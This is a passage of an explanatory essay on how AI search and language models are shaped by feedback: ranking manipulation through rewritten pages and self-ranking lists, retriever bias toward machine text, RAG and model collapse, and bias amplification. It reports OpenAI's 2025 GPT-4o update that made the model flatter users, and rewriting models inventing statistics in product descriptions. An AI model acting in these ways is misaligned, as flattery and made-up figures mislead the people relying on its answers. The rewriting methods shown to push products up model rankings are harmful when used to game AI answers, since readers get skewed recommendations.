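In those tests, the researchers changed only one of the five pages. When they added citations to all five, the page that Google ranked fifth more than doubled its share on average, while the top page lost 30% of its share. They welcomed this as a chance for small sites, but the five shares always add up to 100%, so one publisher can gain only if another loses. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found that most rewriting methods did very little, and that the gains shrank as more publishers used the methods. Ordinary SEO, which moves a page up the list that the model reads, worked much better.

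In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods on real web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each, with the same specifications and almost the same price. One page had the original text, and each of the other five had a version rewritten by a different method. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then ranked the six pages. One method, which repeatedly revises a text based on how language models rank it, took first place for 66–76% of brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

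The effect was large but not universal. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked the same texts, it put this method's products close to last on average. Any two of the three search systems agreed on the best product for only 49–66% of brands. ChatGPT also showed position bias, since the winning method succeeded 74% of the time with the links in one order and 94% with the order reversed. The researchers gave the systems the page addresses, so the test doesn't show whether the systems would have found the pages on their own.

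Kong and colleagues also used a program to check the numbers in the rewritten descriptions. It flagged 86 of the 400 descriptions for figures that contradicted the product's specifications or had no basis in them. These included all 80 descriptions from the method that adds statistics. Language models apparently make up statistics when they are told to add them but have none.

### Brands that rank themselves first

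Many companies have tried the simpler tactic of publishing a list of the best products in their field with their own at the top. *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, by the search consultant Lily Ray, examines how Google's AI Overviews treat these lists. Ray collected the answers to 100 queries about business software on three dates between April and June 2026, and 80 of the queries produced an AI Overview. When an answer cited a company's own list, it left that company out of its recommendations 69% of the time (224 of 323 cases), and it often recommended rivals the list had mentioned.

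By October the figure had risen to 83%, according to *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo points out that Ray has a commercial interest, because consultancies like hers sell help to companies that Google has demoted. A finding that low-effort tactics backfire is good for that business. But Ray published the queries and the method, so others can check the result.

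A bigger problem is that the 83% figure has no baseline. An obscure company might have been missing from even more answers if it had never published a list. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from Scrunch, a marketing software company, that include a comparison. Answers that cited a company's own list mentioned the company 39% of the time, compared with 19% for other answers, and recommended it 7% of the time, compared with 4%. Both sets of figures could be right, since most companies that rank themselves first don't get recommended but may still do better than they would without the list. Scrunch's comparison also has a weakness, because AI systems may be more likely to cite lists from companies that are already well known.

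So far this looks a lot like the early history of search. Ray found that the companies AI Overviews did recommend had far more links and mentions on other sites. Google seems to be discounting what publishers say about themselves and relying on what others say, as Brin and Page did in 1998. A market has followed, as it did with links. Ray reports in *Prediction* (2026) that firms now openly sell mentions in other people's lists, usually without any talk of disclosure. Google's John Mueller said in October that its systems would eventually catch up with such tactics (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*).

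### Does retrieval favour machine-written text?

Before a model can use a page in an answer, a program called a retriever must find it. A neural retriever turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers best match the query's. In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers tended to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. If that were always true, publishers who used language models would have an advantage even if they weren't trying to manipulate anything.

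Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, got the same result with four retrievers, but noticed that all four had trained on MS MARCO, a collection of queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. They therefore tested some retrievers before and after this training. One of them, Contriever, had to match scientific claims with evidence. Before training on MS MARCO, it ranked the correct human-written passage first for 27.7% of claims and the machine-written version first for 22.7%. After training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

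*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels tended to rank machine-written text higher on every collection, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results.

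Huang and colleagues think the relevance labels cause retrievers to favour machine-written text. Passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest and to use slightly more specific words. Machine-written text has the same traits, so a retriever that learns to reward those traits will favour it. Researchers still dispute how much fluency explains. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributed the bias to the retrievers' preference for predictable text, but Xion and Nejdl found that predictability, measured with the retrievers themselves, matched relevance little better than chance. In Huang and colleagues' data, the correlation between predictability and a passage's score was only 0.02 to 0.03.

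Whatever the exact cause, rankers before Panda had a similar weakness, which content farms exploited.

Machine text can also dominate results without a biased retriever. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim of the search company NAVER took ten web pages for each of 1,000 queries and gradually added 20 articles that a small language model had written from those pages. Once all 20 were in, they made up 67% of the pages but 81% of the top ten results under BM25, an old word-matching formula. The researchers had instructed the model to include distinctive words from the original pages, which BM25 weights heavily.

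Answer accuracy hardly changed, staying between 67% and 71%. Yu and colleagues warn that the sources became less varied, which the accuracy figures don't show. But the ranking was partly justified, because 67% of the machine-written articles contained the right answer, compared with 52% of the original pages.

### Answers built from earlier answers

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when people publish a model's answers as articles and the model finds those articles the next time somebody asks. They used models from three companies and 1,019 questions. In one version, they asked a model the same question ten times, using a handful of web pages as sources. They then had the model expand one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the sources with the article, and repeated the process.

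About 80% of the 1,528 simulations ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. Asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, the model at first gave ten different lists. After five rounds, all ten answers named the same people. One of them had appeared in only half of the original answers, while a streamer who had appeared often at first was gone. Different streamers remained when the researchers repeated the simulation, so much of the outcome was due to chance.

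This resembles the two-page click example, where whichever page starts on top stays there. It also happens fast, because the model doesn't need retraining. A single article written by the model could start the collapse, since the model cited its own articles more often than other sources of similar quality.

The simulations probably exaggerate the danger. Only the model publishes anything new in them, and two of the three versions assume that a search would return the model's articles. The researchers also work for Graphite, a marketing firm with an interest in how AI systems select what to mention in their answers.

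### Model collapse

The slower version of this loop happens through training. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed that if each model learns from text written by the previous model, the text becomes less varied and eventually stops resembling the original data. They called this "model collapse".

Suppose one article in 100 mentions that a certain sewing machine needs an unusual belt. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 100 new articles. The chance that none of them mentions the belt is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model learns only from those articles, the fact is permanently lost. Otherwise, it could still disappear in a later round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and about 84% after ten. Common facts are much less likely to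 disappear, so rare ones are lost first.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that model collapse depends on discarding the old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, each one partly or wholly on stories by its predecessors. When new stories replaced the old ones, the models got worse with every generation. When the researchers kept the original stories and added the new ones, the models stayed as good as the first or improved slightly.

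They also proved this for a simple type of model that fits a straight-line relationship. Suppose the random error from one batch of data has a variance of 1. If each batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, and the variance is 10 after ten generations. If the company keeps everything, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so it adds just 1/100. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never goes above about 1.65. Retraining on the whole history calmed the swings in the link example for the same reason, because each new round counts for less.

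Making more data isn't enough by itself. If the company discards the old data but makes each new batch bigger, so that the tenth is ten times the size of the first, the total error grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which increases slowly but without limit. In experiments like this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language models still got worse.

Keeping the original data prevents collapse, but some damage remains. In the calculation, the variance ends up at 1.65, compared with 1 for a model trained only on the original data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same point about accumulated data in general, that too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models still worsened slowly with the original photographs kept in the training data, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

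Another remedy is to keep adding new real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) summarises earlier work that found this effective. Paid raters supply such data for a search engine, and in the link example, scoring one page in ten was enough.

Unlike web spam, which grows because people profit from it, model collapse results from sampling errors that no one intends or corrects. Collapse may be less of a threat on the real web than in the laboratory. Machines now write about as many new articles as people do, according to Druck and Smith, but people still choose much of the machine-written text that gets published, and archives preserve the web from before language models.

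### When feedback amplifies a bias

Keeping the old data protects a model against random errors, but not against errors that are always in the same direction. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied when a model's outputs amplify a bias in its training data, and found that the bias stays fairly stable if the outputs have the same proportions as that data.

Suppose 60 out of 100 reviews recommend brand A and 40 recommend brand B. If a model copies these proportions and writes 100 more reviews, 60 of them recommend A, and A's share stays at 60%. If the model always gives the most common answer, all 100 new reviews recommend A, and its share rises to 80%. Another 100 reviews raise it to 87%. The original reviews are still there, but they make up less and less of the total.

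New human reviews limit this effect. If people add 100 reviews, 60 of them for A, each time the model adds 100 for A, then A's share approaches 80% instead of 100%. That is still well above 60%, so the amount of human data matters less here than whether the model reproduces its variety.

Position bias is the closest counterpart in search. A search engine can measure it by swapping two results, but a language model developer can't easily run a similar test for a shift in the content of millions of web pages.

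### Tuning a model on users' approval

Developers also adjust their models according to what users like. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

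A thumbs-up has much the same weakness as a click. It records what pleased someone at the time, which may not be what served them best. For example, someone with a bad business plan may well prefer an answer that praises it.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' reactions couldn't reveal the problem because OpenAI had trained the model on users' reactions. The experts were an independent check, as raters are for a search engine.

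The episode shows what one round of training on a poor signal can do, but it isn't a full example of a feedback loop. OpenAI withdrew the model before anyone could see whether flattery changed how people voted, and whether training on those votes would have made the next model worse. There was also no counterpart to the publishers, since nobody outside the company stood to gain from the flattery.

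### What is harder to undo

When Google demotes a page, the next person who searches may not see it. A language model that trained on the page keeps what it learned, even if the publisher deletes the page. To correct this, the developer has to retrain the model or adjust its behaviour some other way. OpenAI could fix GPT-4o quickly because the problem came with a single update and the previous version was still available. If an error comes from the model's original training, there may be no good earlier version to restore.

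Systems that search before they answer fall in between. They can drop a bad source at once, and the change Ray measured took only months. But the model that writes the answer may still repeat something it learned from similar pages in training.

Answers also rely on fewer sources than a results page offers. Aggarwal and colleagues' system read five pages, so one planted page was a fifth of the evidence. A person looking at ten results can skip the one that seems dubious, and that choice gives the search engine some information. AI summaries produce much less of this information. Ray cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a link inside a summary in 1% of visits.

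One company's language model can also affect another's. Google's ranking mistakes mostly stay in Google's own logs, and Bing doesn't inherit them unless it trains on Google's data. A language model's mistakes can end up on public pages that any developer may collect, so a company that removed its own model's text would still be training on its rivals'. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as original data. Druck and Smith describe a 2025 simulation by Wang and colleagues in which different language models wrote to and read from a shared collection of documents and gradually became more alike.

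Having several models may help a little, because their random errors can partly cancel out, but any shared preferences would remain. If every model favoured the same kind of writing, publishers would only need to learn one style. Kong and colleagues' results suggest that models' preferences still differ, since the rewriting method that did best on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok came close to last on Claude.
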